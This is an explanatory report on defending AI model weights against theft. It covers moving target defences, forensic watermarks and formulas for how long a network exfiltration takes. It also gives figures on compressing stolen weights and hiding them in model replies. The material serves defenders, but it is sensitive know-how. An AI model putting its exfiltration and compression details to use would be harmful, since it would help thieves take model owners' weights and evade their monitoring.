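# Moving target defences and forensic watermarks against the theft of AI model weights

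## What is being protected, and from whom?

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind a chatbot, predicts the next piece of a text by putting the text so far through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds, and training adjusts them little by little until the predictions are good. The weights are then stored in files, and anyone who has the files can run the model on suitable computers. Companies that keep their best models private therefore have to guard the weights. Two of the less common ways to do so are moving target defences, which keep changing a system so that an intruder's knowledge of it goes out of date, and forensic watermarks, hidden marks that show which copy of the weights leaked.

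The American research organisation RAND (2024) explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* why a thief would go for the weights rather than the training data or the source code. The weights contain the results of everything expensive about building a model, including the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing time, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) by RAND's estimate. Besides computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, which is small, familiar to many employees and perhaps possible to infer from the weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this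 to someone running a private copy, and it cannot recall the copy. By 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

### Two ways to lose a copy

The first way to steal weights is a break-in. A persistent attacker is an intruder who stays hidden in a system for weeks or months to reach a goal, and weight exfiltration is the copying of weights out of the owner's systems without permission. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker of this kind and tests both defences on language models. The attacker has already broken into a server that answers customers' requests and can read the unencrypted weights there, but has no physical access to the server and so must send the weights out over the network. The owner inspects outgoing traffic, so the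 attacker hides the data inside replies that look ordinary, which is called steganography.

The second way needs no break-in, because owners sometimes give the weights to someone else. RAND's list of environments that need protection includes the case where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. Such a recipient, or one of its employees, may leak the files deliberately or through carelessness. Controls on the owner's network cannot prevent this, because the recipient already has a complete copy. If ten organisations received identical files, the owner cannot tell from a leaked file which of them it came from.

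A dishonest employee falls somewhere between the two. Limits on network traffic do not slow down an employee who takes the weights out of the building on a drive, but that copy may still contain a watermark.

Distillation differs from both of these routes. Someone puts many questions to a model and trains a new model on the answers. RAND treats this as a form of weight theft because the new model behaves like the original, although no weights change hands. Brown and colleagues leave it out, and note that models made this way typically perform well below the model they imitate. Reconfiguring the owner's servers does not change the answers an imitator learns from, and a watermark written into the original's weights does not pass to a newly trained model. A related technique, model extraction, works out actual weights from a model's answers. Researchers have recovered one part of several OpenAI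 models this way, but the experts RAND interviewed about extraction ranged from calling it very easy to calling it obviously infeasible.

### One defence before the loss, one after it

A moving target defence repeatedly changes a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge or foothold expires. The time between two changes is the refresh interval. An intruder may have spent weeks learning where the weights are and how to reach them, and the next change makes some of that work useless. Brown and colleagues tested a version that rotates the weights themselves without changing the model's answers, so that fragments copied at different times no longer fit together, but they also found that an attacker can realign the fragments. Any defence of this kind has to act before the theft is complete, because a whole copy keeps working however often the owner rearranges the servers. For the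 same reason, it does not work against a recipient who lawfully received all the weights at once.

A forensic watermark is a hidden mark that the owner writes into the weights, different for each copy. Its payload, the message it carries, might be a recipient's number, or a server and a time. If the weights turn up elsewhere, the owner can read the mark to learn which copy they came from. This can help the security team work out where to look for the vulnerability, and can support a legal claim. The mark does not stop anyone from copying or running the model, though it may make recipients more careful if they know about it. It can be used against both routes, but only if the owner obtains the leaked weights, which may not happen if a thief runs them in private. Brown and colleagues found that the mark took few resources to add and survived some ordinary further training, but they did not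 test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

### How long a theft takes

For an intruder who has to work over the network, the size of the weights decides a great deal. The time a theft takes is the amount of data to be moved divided by the outflow that escapes notice. Brown and colleagues write this as

$$T = \frac{M \times c}{E \times N \times s}$$

where $T$ is the number of days, $M$ the size of the model in bits, $c$ the fraction of that size left after compression, $E$ the number of bits that an average user receives per day, $N$ the number of user accounts under the attacker's control, and $s$ the share of each reply that can hold hidden data. If the owner has a fixed chance $p$ of noticing the intruder on any given day, the chance of staying unnoticed for the whole theft is $(1-p)^T$.

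Their example is a model of roughly GPT-4's supposed size, with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, or $2.88 \times 10^{13}$ bits (3.6 terabytes). They assume a service that sends out only text, about ten pages, or 240,000 bits, per user per day. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts, 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of each reply. At the resulting rate of $4.8 \times 10^9$ bits a day, the theft takes 6,000 days, more than sixteen years, or about 188 days if the weights are compressed 32 times. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, the attacker has about a 0.25% chance of stealing the uncompressed weights undetected and about an 83% chance of doing so with the compressed ones.

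Services that also send pictures, sound or video let far more data out. Applying the same formula to Brown and colleagues' estimates for those services gives the following times, with the chance of escaping notice in brackets.

| What users receive | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days (0.25%) | 188 days (83%) |
| Text and images | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (99.6%) |
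| Text, images and voice | 5.9 days (99.4%) | 4.4 hours (over 99.9%) |
| Text, images, voice and video | 3.7 hours (over 99.9%) | 7 minutes (over 99.9%) |

These figures are rough, and the probabilities in particular depend on guesses. A daily detection chance of 0.1% means that an intruder lasts 1,000 days on average. That is not absurd, since RAND says most groups of this type persist for years before anyone discovers them, but Brown and colleagues call the value highly situational. Either a daily detection chance of 1% or a limit of 20,000 accounts would cut the attacker's chance of success in the compressed text-only case from 83% to about 15%. The model also favours the attacker by treating detection as equally likely however much data the intruder sends, and by leaving out the computing that compression would require on the owner's own machines, which might itself reveal the intruder.

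Any delay to a leak also helps the defender in a way the formula leaves out, even if the intruder is never caught. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a leak spread over months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. A leak over days or weeks gives the owner's staff a chance to step in, while the fastest leaks are over before anyone can react.

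The defender can act on most of the terms in the formula. Upload limits cap the total outflow at what honest customers need. Inference verification uses a separate trusted server to check whether the model would plausibly have produced each outgoing reply, which reduces the share of the reply that can hide data. For one open model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues report that this left less than 0.5% of the information available for smuggling and slowed the attacker more than 200-fold. Brown and colleagues also tried to train a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but gained only 3 to 10%.

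A moving target defence, if it works, forces the attacker to finish within a single refresh interval. In the compressed text-only case, an attacker can move less than 4% of the model in a week, so a weekly change would defeat the theft if pieces from different weeks could not be joined. With images added, though, the attacker would have the whole compressed model by the fourth day.

### How far the weights will compress

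The jump from 0.25% to 83% depends on 32-fold compression, so it matters whether a thief could compress a model that much and still have a useful one. Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but usually no more than four times, because the compressed model has to work immediately and at full speed. Brown and colleagues observe that a thief has no such constraint and can accept a badly damaged copy, then repair it with further training at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

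The experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. The model was compressed to three sizes, and each version was then trained on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original's training data. The main measure was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the uncompressed model scored 56.5.

| Bits per weight | MMLU after repair | MMLU with a standard compression method |
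|---|---|---|
| 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |

A model that started from random weights and received the same repair training scored 25.6, about the same as guessing. The knowledge in the repaired models must therefore have survived the compression, not come from the extra training.

The strongest result in the study is at 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. They also report no loss in performance. The model's MMLU score did stay within 1.6 points of the original, but its error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69. The 188-day case requires 32-fold compression, which leaves half a bit per weight. At 0.58 bits, the nearest level they tried, the model had lost eight points. A thief would still have a useful model, but a weaker one than the owner's.

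The effect on larger models, which are the ones worth stealing, is less clear. Qwen2-7B, with about 7 billion weights, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at 1.5 bits per weight, a much larger loss than the small model had at a smaller size. But it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as the small model, so the two results are hard to compare. The study's headline figure of 100-fold compression comes from Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-weight model. Brown and colleagues measured only how far that model's compressed weights were from the originals. The distance stayed small down to 0.1 bits per weight, which would be 160-fold compression. They lacked the computing resources to check whether the model still worked. Compression of about 14-fold therefore has good experimental support on one small model, but 100-fold is an extrapolation that an owner would be unwise to rely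 on or to dismiss.

### Where the defences stand in security guidance

Smuggling data out through replies is only one stage of one kind of theft. RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery, armed break-ins and military takeover. Strong protection against one category does not make up for weakness in another, which limits what a moving target defence can contribute. Such a defence may hinder an intruder who relies on knowing the network, but it will do little to stop one who has bribed the person in charge of changing the network.

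RAND used interviews with 32 experts and a literature review to define five security levels, each based on the attackers that a system should be able to withstand. It lists the measures needed for each level, which include those of all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, a log of who had access |
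| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

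RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its summary tables for the five levels list neither moving target defences nor watermarks. RAND probably omitted watermarks because it set aside planning for what happens after a theft, the only time a watermark is useful. It also says that it left out AI-specific measures with little evidence behind them, which in 2024 would have included rotating weights.

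The more recent *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the highest level, SL5. It is a preliminary draft for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The assumed opponent has the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, up to $1 billion and years to work. The draft names neither moving target defences nor forensic watermarks. The omission may not mean much, because this first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and a company could add a watermark far more quickly. The requirement closest to a moving target defence is to encrypt links between sites with two devices from different suppliers, which provides variety that does not change over time but keeps a flaw in one device from exposing the traffic.

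For theft over the network, Thiergart and colleagues rely instead on a physical cap on how much data can leave the isolated zones that hold the weights. The cap is meant to work even if nobody notices the intruder. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. According to the draft, the weights must be much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and the exact limits, still an open question, should depend on the size of the model. If a thief can make do with 1.15 bits per weight, as in the compression results, a cap based on the size of the files on disk is about 14 times too high.

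## What does a moving target defence change?

Moving target defence began as a way to stop ordinary computer break-ins, years before there were large language models to steal. In October 2008 the US government launched a "National Cyber Leap Year" and asked the technical community for ideas that would fundamentally change computer security. It sorted the 238 responses into five themes, including moving target defence. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates federal research in those fields, held a summit on the themes in August 2009. In the *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 Co-Chairs' Report* (2009), the co-chairs wrote that they wanted moving target defence to make an attack work at most once.

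Moving target defence is based on the premise that static systems favour attackers. Organisations tend to keep the same network addresses, software and settings for long periods, a habit from a time when designers valued simplicity and did not worry about malicious users. An attacker can watch such a system for months, list its weak points and plan an attack, and can often reuse that attack elsewhere. The owner can repair the flaws it knows about, but not the ones that only the attacker has found. The summit's co-chairs accepted that some flaws will always remain and proposed to keep changing the system around them.

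According to *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011), the hope is that while an attacker studies the system and builds an attack, the system will change enough to spoil the attack. This only works if the attack depends on some fact about the system and that fact expires before the attacker can use it. An attack that depends on no such fact, or that takes seconds to prepare and carry out, still gets through.

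The chapter appeared in *Moving Target Defense*, a book edited by Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues (2011). According to NITRD's *Report on Implementing the Federal Cybersecurity Research and Development Strategy* (2014), US agencies were already funding such work. In June 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme that later produced a tool for generating many versions of the same application. The versions behave identically in normal use but do not share vulnerabilities. The Air Force Research Laboratory started its own initiative in the 2011 fiscal year, and the federal research plan of December 2011 included moving targets among its themes. Some of the techniques were much older. Since the 1970s, engineers have run several independently written versions of a program side by side so that one faulty version does not stop the service.

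### What to move, when and how

Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, describe any moving target defence as a triple:

$$\langle M, T, C \rangle$$

$C$ is the set of configurations the system can take, $T$ is the rule for when it switches, and $M$ is the rule that picks the next configuration. For a server that changes its network address, $C$ might be a million addresses, $T$ might be "every ten minutes" and $M$ might be a random draw.

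Almost anything can go into $C$. *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) gives examples that range from web server software and network addresses to operating systems and processors. The set has to be large, or the attacker can try every value. Its members also have to differ in a way that matters to the attack. As NITRD pointed out in 2009, identical copies of a server probably share the same flaw, so switching between them achieves little.

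The simplest choice for $T$ is a fixed interval. An interval that is too long gives the attacker time to look around and break in, while one that is too short disrupts the service and wastes resources when nobody is attacking. Random intervals make the next change harder to predict. A system can also move only when an alarm goes off. This uses fewer resources but relies on detecting the attacker, which is a serious weakness against a persistent attacker who takes care not to set off alarms. Some designs move as soon as an alarm goes off, and after a maximum time even without one. An owner worried about slow theft of weights would want that maximum, because the theft may never trigger an alarm.

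As for $M$, Sengupta and colleagues define it as a function $M: H \to C$, which takes the history of past configurations, $H$, and returns the next one. They insist that it must be random, because an attacker who watches a predictable rotation for long enough will learn it. Cho and colleagues classify the changes themselves by what they do to the system:

- Shuffling rearranges what is already there, for example by giving each server a new address.
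- Diversity replaces a component with a different one that does the same job, such as Linux for Windows.
- Redundancy keeps several copies of a component, so that the service survives if an attacker takes over one of them.

Shuffling, diversity and redundancy work best together. Shuffling has little effect if there are only one or two kinds of software to shuffle, and redundancy without diversity can help an attacker by offering more places to exploit the same flaw.

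Researchers disagree about whether decoys count as moving target defence. Decoys are fake servers that waste an intruder's time and reveal that someone is looking around. NITRD included them in 2009 and suggested using on the order of 10,000 decoys for each real target. Cho and colleagues include them only when they change what the attacker can reach, because moving target defence in the strict sense does not give anyone false information.

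### Four mechanisms

**Randomised memory layout.** A running program keeps its instructions and data at numbered positions in the computer's memory. Many attacks exploit a programming error to make the program jump to a position the attacker chooses, which is only useful if the attacker knows what is there. With a randomised layout, the operating system picks new positions for the program's main parts each time the program starts, so an attack written for one layout will usually crash the program instead of taking it over. Mainstream operating systems have had this feature for years, which makes it the most widely used of the four mechanisms. However, the layout normally stays the same until the program restarts. If a server program runs for a month, an attacker who discovers its layout on the second day can use it for the rest of the month.

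**Changing network addresses.** Machines need a server's address to send it data. In a typical design, a controller keeps a private table that matches each server with a temporary address. At every change, it draws new addresses at random, updates the table and redirects authorised traffic so that it still reaches the right server. Any addresses an attacker found by scanning the network before the change now lead nowhere or to the wrong machines. Because a sudden change could cut off users, one design in Sengupta and colleagues' survey lets frequently moved servers briefly keep their old address alongside the new one.

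Official use of address changing is also relatively well documented. NITRD reported in 2014 that ARCSYNE, the Air Force laboratory's address-hopping system, was entering pilot projects with other agencies. The Department of Homeland Security was paying for a version meant to change addresses at least ten times a second on a network link of nearly 10 gigabits per second. These figures were targets, not test results, and the agencies were describing their own programmes. In an expert poll that Cho and colleagues describe, network randomisation came last for cost and effectiveness, while memory randomisation was among the best.

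**Rebuilding a server from a clean image** removes any malicious programs, altered settings or secret accounts on it. The owner first prepares the image, a file that contains the operating system and software in a known good state. On a schedule, a management system starts a new server from the image, directs customers' requests to it, and then shuts down and erases the old server. The federal work that NITRD describes included servers that clean themselves and virtual machines that discard all changes after use. One experiment in Sengupta and colleagues' survey switched between different operating systems every 60 to 300 seconds. It could switch this quickly because several machines were already running and it only had to redirect the traffic.

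The main weakness of rebuilding is that the new server has the same flaws as the old one unless someone has changed the image, so an intruder can get back in the same way. If the intruder adds malicious software to the image, every rebuild reinstalls it.

**Short-lived credentials.** Programs use digital keys or tokens to prove their identity to one another, much as people use passwords. A stolen conventional key may work for years. In a system with short-lived credentials, a central issuer checks a program's identity and gives it a token that expires after a set time, such as an hour, and the program has to request a new one before then. A thief who copies the token to another machine loses access within the hour, but one who controls the program's own server can wait there for the next token. NITRD's 2014 list of moving target techniques does not name short-lived credentials, and many engineers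 would call them access control. They belong here because they limit how long a stolen token works.

### From first look to theft

How much an intruder loses depends on how far they have got. The table below applies the four mechanisms to a persistent attacker who is trying to steal weights from a running server.

| Stage | Memory layout | Network addresses | Rebuilding | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
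| Reconnaissance | Little effect | Maps of the network go out of date | Notes on the software go out of date only if the image changes | Little effect |
| Entry | Attacks that rely on fixed memory positions usually fail | The attacker must find the server again | The same flaw stays open unless the image changes | Keys stolen earlier may have expired |
| Staying in | Little effect once the intruder has another way to run programs | Saved routes to other internal machines stop working | Installed programs and secret accounts disappear | Copied tokens expire, but an intruder on the server can collect new ones |
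| Taking data out | No effect | No effect if the data leaves in replies to customers | The transfer stops until the intruder gets back in | May block access to stored weights, but not to weights already in memory |

Protection is weakest in the last row, which is the longest stage of weight theft. According to Sengupta and colleagues, most work changes the parts of a system that an attacker exploits to get in, and few designs change the defences that an intruder meets when trying to get data out. They suggest this is because an owner can use such designs only after identifying an attack with high accuracy. Most detection systems also inspect incoming traffic, not outgoing.

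Rebuilding is the only one of the four that directly interrupts a long transfer. In Brown and colleagues' example of a text-only service, stealing the compressed weights takes about 188 days. If the owner rebuilt the server every week, the intruder would lose access 26 times before finishing and would have to break in again each time. Each break-in would give the owner another chance to notice. But the intruder keeps whatever has already left the network, and the new server holds the same weights, so the transfer can resume where it stopped. The owner would have to change the weights to make the stolen pieces useless.

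### What can move on a server that holds weights

On such a server, internal addresses, memory layouts and tokens are easy to change because they take up almost no space. The machines that pass customers' requests to the model are also easy to change because they are ordinary servers. The weights are harder to move because they are so large. Brown and colleagues' example model occupies 3.6 terabytes, which takes 48 minutes to copy to a new server over a link of 10 gigabits per second and about five minutes over a link ten times as fast. A switch every 60 to 300 seconds, as in the operating-system experiment, would leave little or no time to answer customers unless a second set of machines stood ready with the weights already loaded. Spare machines are a modest expense for a website, but for a large model they would include the specialised chips that run it, which are costly to leave idle.

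Slower rebuilding looks practical. If an owner has 100 copies of the model in service and rebuilds them one at a time, at 48 minutes each, the whole fleet takes a little over three days, with only 1% of its capacity out of use at any moment. This counts only the copying time, so the full process would take longer, but a weekly cycle seems realistic.

Diversity is harder to achieve than shuffling or rebuilding. A defender can choose from several well-tested web servers and operating systems, but companies often tune the software that runs a large model to one type of chip. Switching to another type would mean adapting and retesting much of it. A model server may therefore have very few alternatives in $C$ for the parts that matter most, even if it has millions of possible addresses.

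Some parts of the system also have to stay fixed. Customers need a stable way to reach the service, and in Brown and colleagues' scenario the stolen data leaves by the same route, hidden in the replies. The scheduler that carries out the changes also stays in place. It holds the current addresses and can start new servers, so an intruder who controls it learns each new configuration as soon as it takes effect. Cho and colleagues note that most designs assume such a scheduler is trustworthy.

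The stored master copy of the weights is the third fixed point, and frequent rebuilding may even make it harder to guard. Each new server has to load the weights from the store, so more rebuilding means more full copies sent out. A transfer of several terabytes would otherwise be rare and an obvious warning sign, but if one happens every 48 minutes, an intruder's transfer is easier to overlook.

An owner has to rely mainly on conventional protection for these fixed parts. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, limiting access by role and keeping the files on secure servers. NITRD's 2009 report suggested breaking each stored file into encrypted pieces and spreading them over several machines, which is closer to a moving target. In its example, each file is spread over five of ten storage servers, and any three of those five are enough to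 rebuild it. A thief who breaks into one server gets nothing usable. Neither approach would stop Brown and colleagues' attacker, who reads the weights on the running server after decryption.

### Scrambling a stored model file

*AI-MTD*, which Gilkarov and Dubin presented at a 2025 conference, uses the name "moving target defence" for a scheme that protects the model files themselves while the owner stores them or sends them to someone else. Gilkarov and Dubin assume that an attacker can intercept, replace or alter the files in transit and can read and write to the protected file's storage location. They also assume that the attacker cannot break standard cryptography, steal the owner's signing key or get past the access controls of the service that distributes the model.

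The owner trains the model inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that other software on the machine cannot read. A program then scrambles the weights and records a mapping, which is needed to put them back in order. The owner signs the scrambled weights and the mapping and uploads them to a cloud service with a hash. The hash is a short code calculated from the weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. When a recipient loads the file, the software checks it with the service. If the file has changed, loading stops and the service sends an alert. Otherwise, the recipient gets the mapping and the software restores the original weights.

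Gilkarov and Dubin tested the scheme on 129 models for images, video, text and sound, the largest about 2.5 gigabytes. Scrambling and restoring the models left all of them unchanged. They then hid data in the weights of the protected files, and the software detected the change every time. Scrambling the largest models took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for Fernet, a common encryption tool, although saving the protected file added about four seconds. An earlier version, *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (2025), reported only that scrambling took less than a minute. It also included a separate tool for removing malicious code from model files.

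The tests provide little evidence about protection against theft. Gilkarov and Dubin report a 100% "attack prevention rate", but this refers to detecting altered files, which the hash could do even if the weights were not scrambled. They did not test whether a thief with the scrambled file could recover the weights without the mapping. Their description suggests that the scrambling mainly reorders the weights. If so, the individual numbers are still in the file, and it is an open question how hard their order would be to reconstruct. There are much stronger grounds for expecting encryption to prevent recovery. The speed comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage, since Fernet is not particularly fast for large files. Gilkarov and Dubin also allow for encrypting the scrambled file. The practical advantage they claim over encryption alone is that a model-sharing site can still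 read the file's general description, such as the number of weights.

It is also doubtful whether the scheme moves in the sense that NITRD or the surveys intended. Gilkarov and Dubin describe scrambling a model when its owner saves it, but they give no interval after which an old copy stops being useful. A thief who copies the scrambled file today and obtains its mapping next year could still restore the model. In that respect the mapping works like an encryption key that the owner keeps apart from the file. The recipient's software also restores the original weights before running the model, so an intruder on the recipient's machine can read them as easily as if the owner had never scrambled the file. Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge this limit and assume that once an attacker has compromised the user, it is already too late.

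## How much does moving slow a persistent attacker?

Address shuffling, which repeatedly gives servers new network addresses, is the easiest moving target defence to quantify. Limited tests had found it effective, but few researchers had worked out its theoretical limits before *Analysis of Network Address Shuffling as a Moving Target Defense* (Carroll, Crouse and colleagues, 2014). Its models show how the attacker's chance of success depends on the size of the network, the number of addresses the attacker tries, the number of vulnerable machines and how often the addresses change.

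Simple arithmetic shows the main effect. Suppose one vulnerable server sits somewhere among $N$ addresses and the attacker tries $k$ of them. If the server stays put, the attacker can cross off each wrong address. If it jumps to a random address after every guess, earlier failures are no help, and each guess has the same $1/N$ chance. The chances of finding the server are then

$$P_{\text{still}} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad P_{\text{moving}} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^k$$

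where the first formula holds up to $k = N$. For a large network this gives:

| Guesses, as a share of all addresses | Server stays put | Server moves after every guess |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 200% | 100% | 86% |

On average, an attacker needs about $N/2$ guesses to find a server that stays put and $N$ to find one that moves after every guess, so moving at most doubles the work. Moving the server less often adds less work.

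Even the factor of two applies only when there is a single target. To find any one of $v$ vulnerable servers among $N$ addresses, an attacker needs an average of $(N+1)/(v+1)$ guesses if the servers stay put and $N/v$ if they move. With 100 vulnerable servers among 65,536 addresses, moving them raises the average from about 649 guesses to 655. A company that runs 100 identical copies of a model would therefore gain almost nothing against an attacker who needs only one of them. Carroll and colleagues likewise concluded that shuffling is an acceptable defence when a few vulnerable systems sit in a large address space, and supported this with simulations and recorded network traffic.

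The arithmetic understates the benefit of shuffling against a slow attacker, because it assumes that finding the server and attacking it happen together. An attacker who maps a network in March and returns in April has to map it again. How much time and risk this adds depends on how fast and how quietly they can scan.

### An attack on randomised memory

The same factor of two appeared in a test with a working attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked the Apache web server on a Linux machine that randomised its memory layout. They had added a programming error to Apache, modelled on a real one in an Oracle product. Because the machine was 32-bit, it had only 16 random bits, or 65,536 possible positions, for the part of memory the attack had to locate. The attack took 216 seconds on average to succeed.

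Apache kept the same layout after each failed guess, so the attack needed 32,768 guesses on average, which took 216 seconds. A fresh layout after every failure would have doubled this to 65,536 guesses, or about seven minutes. Shacham and colleagues concluded that re-randomising, however often, improves security against guessing by at most a factor of two. They thought increasing the number of possible layouts was far more useful, and considered a move to 64-bit computers the most promising remedy. At the same guessing speed, sixteen more random bits would have lengthened the attack to about 164 days.

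Critics objected at the time that the test server accepted 150 connections at once, which many other programs would not, so 216 seconds is a poor guide to how long such an attack takes in general. The objection does not affect the factor of two, which follows from counting guesses. Owners usually get more protection for their money by adding configurations than by switching faster between a few.

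The attack was also easy to notice, since wrong guesses crashed the processes that handled them. But Shacham and colleagues found no good response for an owner who detects it. The owner can take the server offline, in which case the attacker has caused an outage, or leave it running until someone finds a fix, which gives the attacker time to get in.

Guessing is not the only way past a moving defence. Evans and colleagues modelled several classes of attack on programs that keep changing their own layout, and predicted only a marginal benefit from the changes against four of them:

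- brute force, which tries every possibility;
- probing, which finds out the current configuration before attacking;
- circumvention, which uses a method that does not depend on whatever is moving;
- deputy attacks, which get a legitimate program to do the attacker's work.

Deputy attacks are probably the most relevant to weights, because Brown and colleagues' intruder sends the data out in the service's own replies.

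### A contest for control

Calculations about guessing stop when the attacker gets in, but a persistent attacker may get in, lose access and come back many times. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) presents a game for studying this. Three of the four researchers worked at RSA Laboratories, part of a security company that a persistent attacker had breached.

In FlipIt, an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can take it at any moment by making a move, which has a fixed cost. For the attacker a move is a break-in, and for the defender it might be a rebuild or a new password. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out who held the resource only by moving. A player's score is

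$$\beta = \gamma - k\alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of time the player holds the resource, $\alpha$ is the number of moves per day and $k$ is the cost of one move, measured in days of control.

Suppose the defender rebuilds a server every $\delta_0$ days and the attacker breaks in every $\delta_1$ days, with neither knowing the other's timetable. If the defender rebuilds at least as often as the attacker breaks in, the chance of a break-in between two rebuilds is $\delta_0/\delta_1$. On average, a break-in happens halfway between rebuilds and lasts until the next rebuild, so the attacker holds the server for a share $\delta_0/(2\delta_1)$ of the time. With weekly rebuilds and a break-in every four weeks, that is 12.5%. If the defender rebuilds every four weeks and the attacker breaks in weekly, the attacker holds the server 87.5% of the time.

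The defender can also move often enough that attacking isn't worthwhile. An attacker who breaks in halfway through an interval gets half an interval of control. If a break-in costs more than that control is worth, the attacker loses by every attempt and does best to give up. So a defender facing an attacker with cost $k_1$ can win outright by moving more often than once every $2k_1$ days. If a break-in costs the equivalent of ten days of control, rebuilding at any interval under 20 days is enough.

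Otherwise, the stable outcome depends on the costs of a rebuild and a break-in. If a rebuild costs a tenth as much as a break-in, the attacker holds the server 5% of the time and makes no net gain. If the costs are equal, each side holds it half the time and neither makes a net gain. This is why van Dijk and colleagues emphasize making the defender's moves cheap.

All of these results assume that the attacker does not know when resets happen. An attacker who learns the schedule can break in just after each reset and keep control for nearly the whole interval. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply this to the common rule that employees change their passwords every 90 days. If the attacker learns the dates, they put the defender's share of control at zero, and they recommend resetting at random intervals. A fixed interval can still deter such an attacker,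 but only if it is shorter than $k_1$, half the limit for an attacker who does not know the schedule.

In their worked example, the defender oddly does best to reset passwords less often when stealing them is cheaper. They assume that a reset costs the company $17 and that control of an email account is worth $2 a day to either side, and stress that the numbers are only illustrative. If stealing a password costs the attacker $20, random resets every ten days on average make the theft pointless. If it costs $18, the defender's best average interval rises to 66 days, and if it costs $4, to 289 days. Against these cheaper attacks, frequent resets would cost more than the control they win back, so the defender resets rarely and the attacker keeps most of the benefit.

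FlipIt only partly fits weight theft, because a defender's move in the game retakes the whole resource at once. For a large organisation, van Dijk and colleagues have in mind something like patching every machine, resetting every password and reinstalling all the critical servers. An owner who rebuilds 100 model servers one after another makes a weaker move, because an intruder with access to several of them can remain on those not yet rebuilt.

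Random timing probably also helps less than it does with passwords, because an intruder who is copying data out learns of a rebuild as soon as the transfer stops. *FlipThem*, which extends the game to several resources, mentions a variant by Laszka and colleagues in which attacks take time and the attacker can see the defender's moves. This variant is closer to weight theft.

The most serious mismatch between FlipIt and weight theft is that FlipIt rewards time in control, while a thief needs control only until the copy is complete. Van Dijk and colleagues say the game suits an attacker who wants lasting control rather than one with a one-time mission.

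### Proofs, simulations and a few real tests

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. The main FlipIt results are proofs, supplemented by numerical experiments for cases the proofs don't cover. Sengupta and colleagues classify moving target defences by stage of development, from mathematical analysis through simulation and emulation to commercial products. Their classification is a useful reminder that a good result at one stage may not hold at the next.

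Testbed experiments are closer to practice. Connell, Pham and Philip (2018), in *Analysis of Concurrent Moving Target*, ran two moving defences together on an experimental network modelled on a realistic use. They used a probability model to analyse how well the pair would work against a multi-step attack and how it would affect availability for ordinary users. They point out that no single moving defence covers the whole range of threats, and that the combined effect of several is hard to predict.

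There is less evidence about people. In the expert poll that Cho and colleagues describe, 120 specialists assessed 39 techniques, and memory randomisation did well while network randomisation did badly. The poll measured effectiveness only by the extra work for the attacker, and it collected opinions rather than results. Researchers have also run behavioural experiments with FlipIt, but how people time their moves in a game is weak evidence of how a skilled team would behave inside a network that kept changing.

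Shacham and colleagues' test stands out because it used a real attack on real software, but it covered only one planted flaw, on a type of computer that large models do not run on. The factor of two for blind guessing is about as certain as anything in this field, but the effect of moving on a months-long theft from a modern model server has so far been calculated rather than tested.

### Rebuilding a server during a 188-day theft

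Such a calculation can at least show which quantities matter. The following one is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from Brown and colleagues' text-only case, in which stealing the compressed model takes 188 days and the attacker has an 83% chance of escaping notice. The owner now rebuilds the server at a fixed interval $R$, and the intruder needs a time $h$ to get back in after each rebuild. The theft then takes

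$$T' = T \times \frac{R}{R - h}$$

where $T$ is the original 188 days. If $h$ is as long as $R$, the intruder never gets anything out. Otherwise the effect depends on the ratio between the two, and on whether the owner might notice each re-entry.

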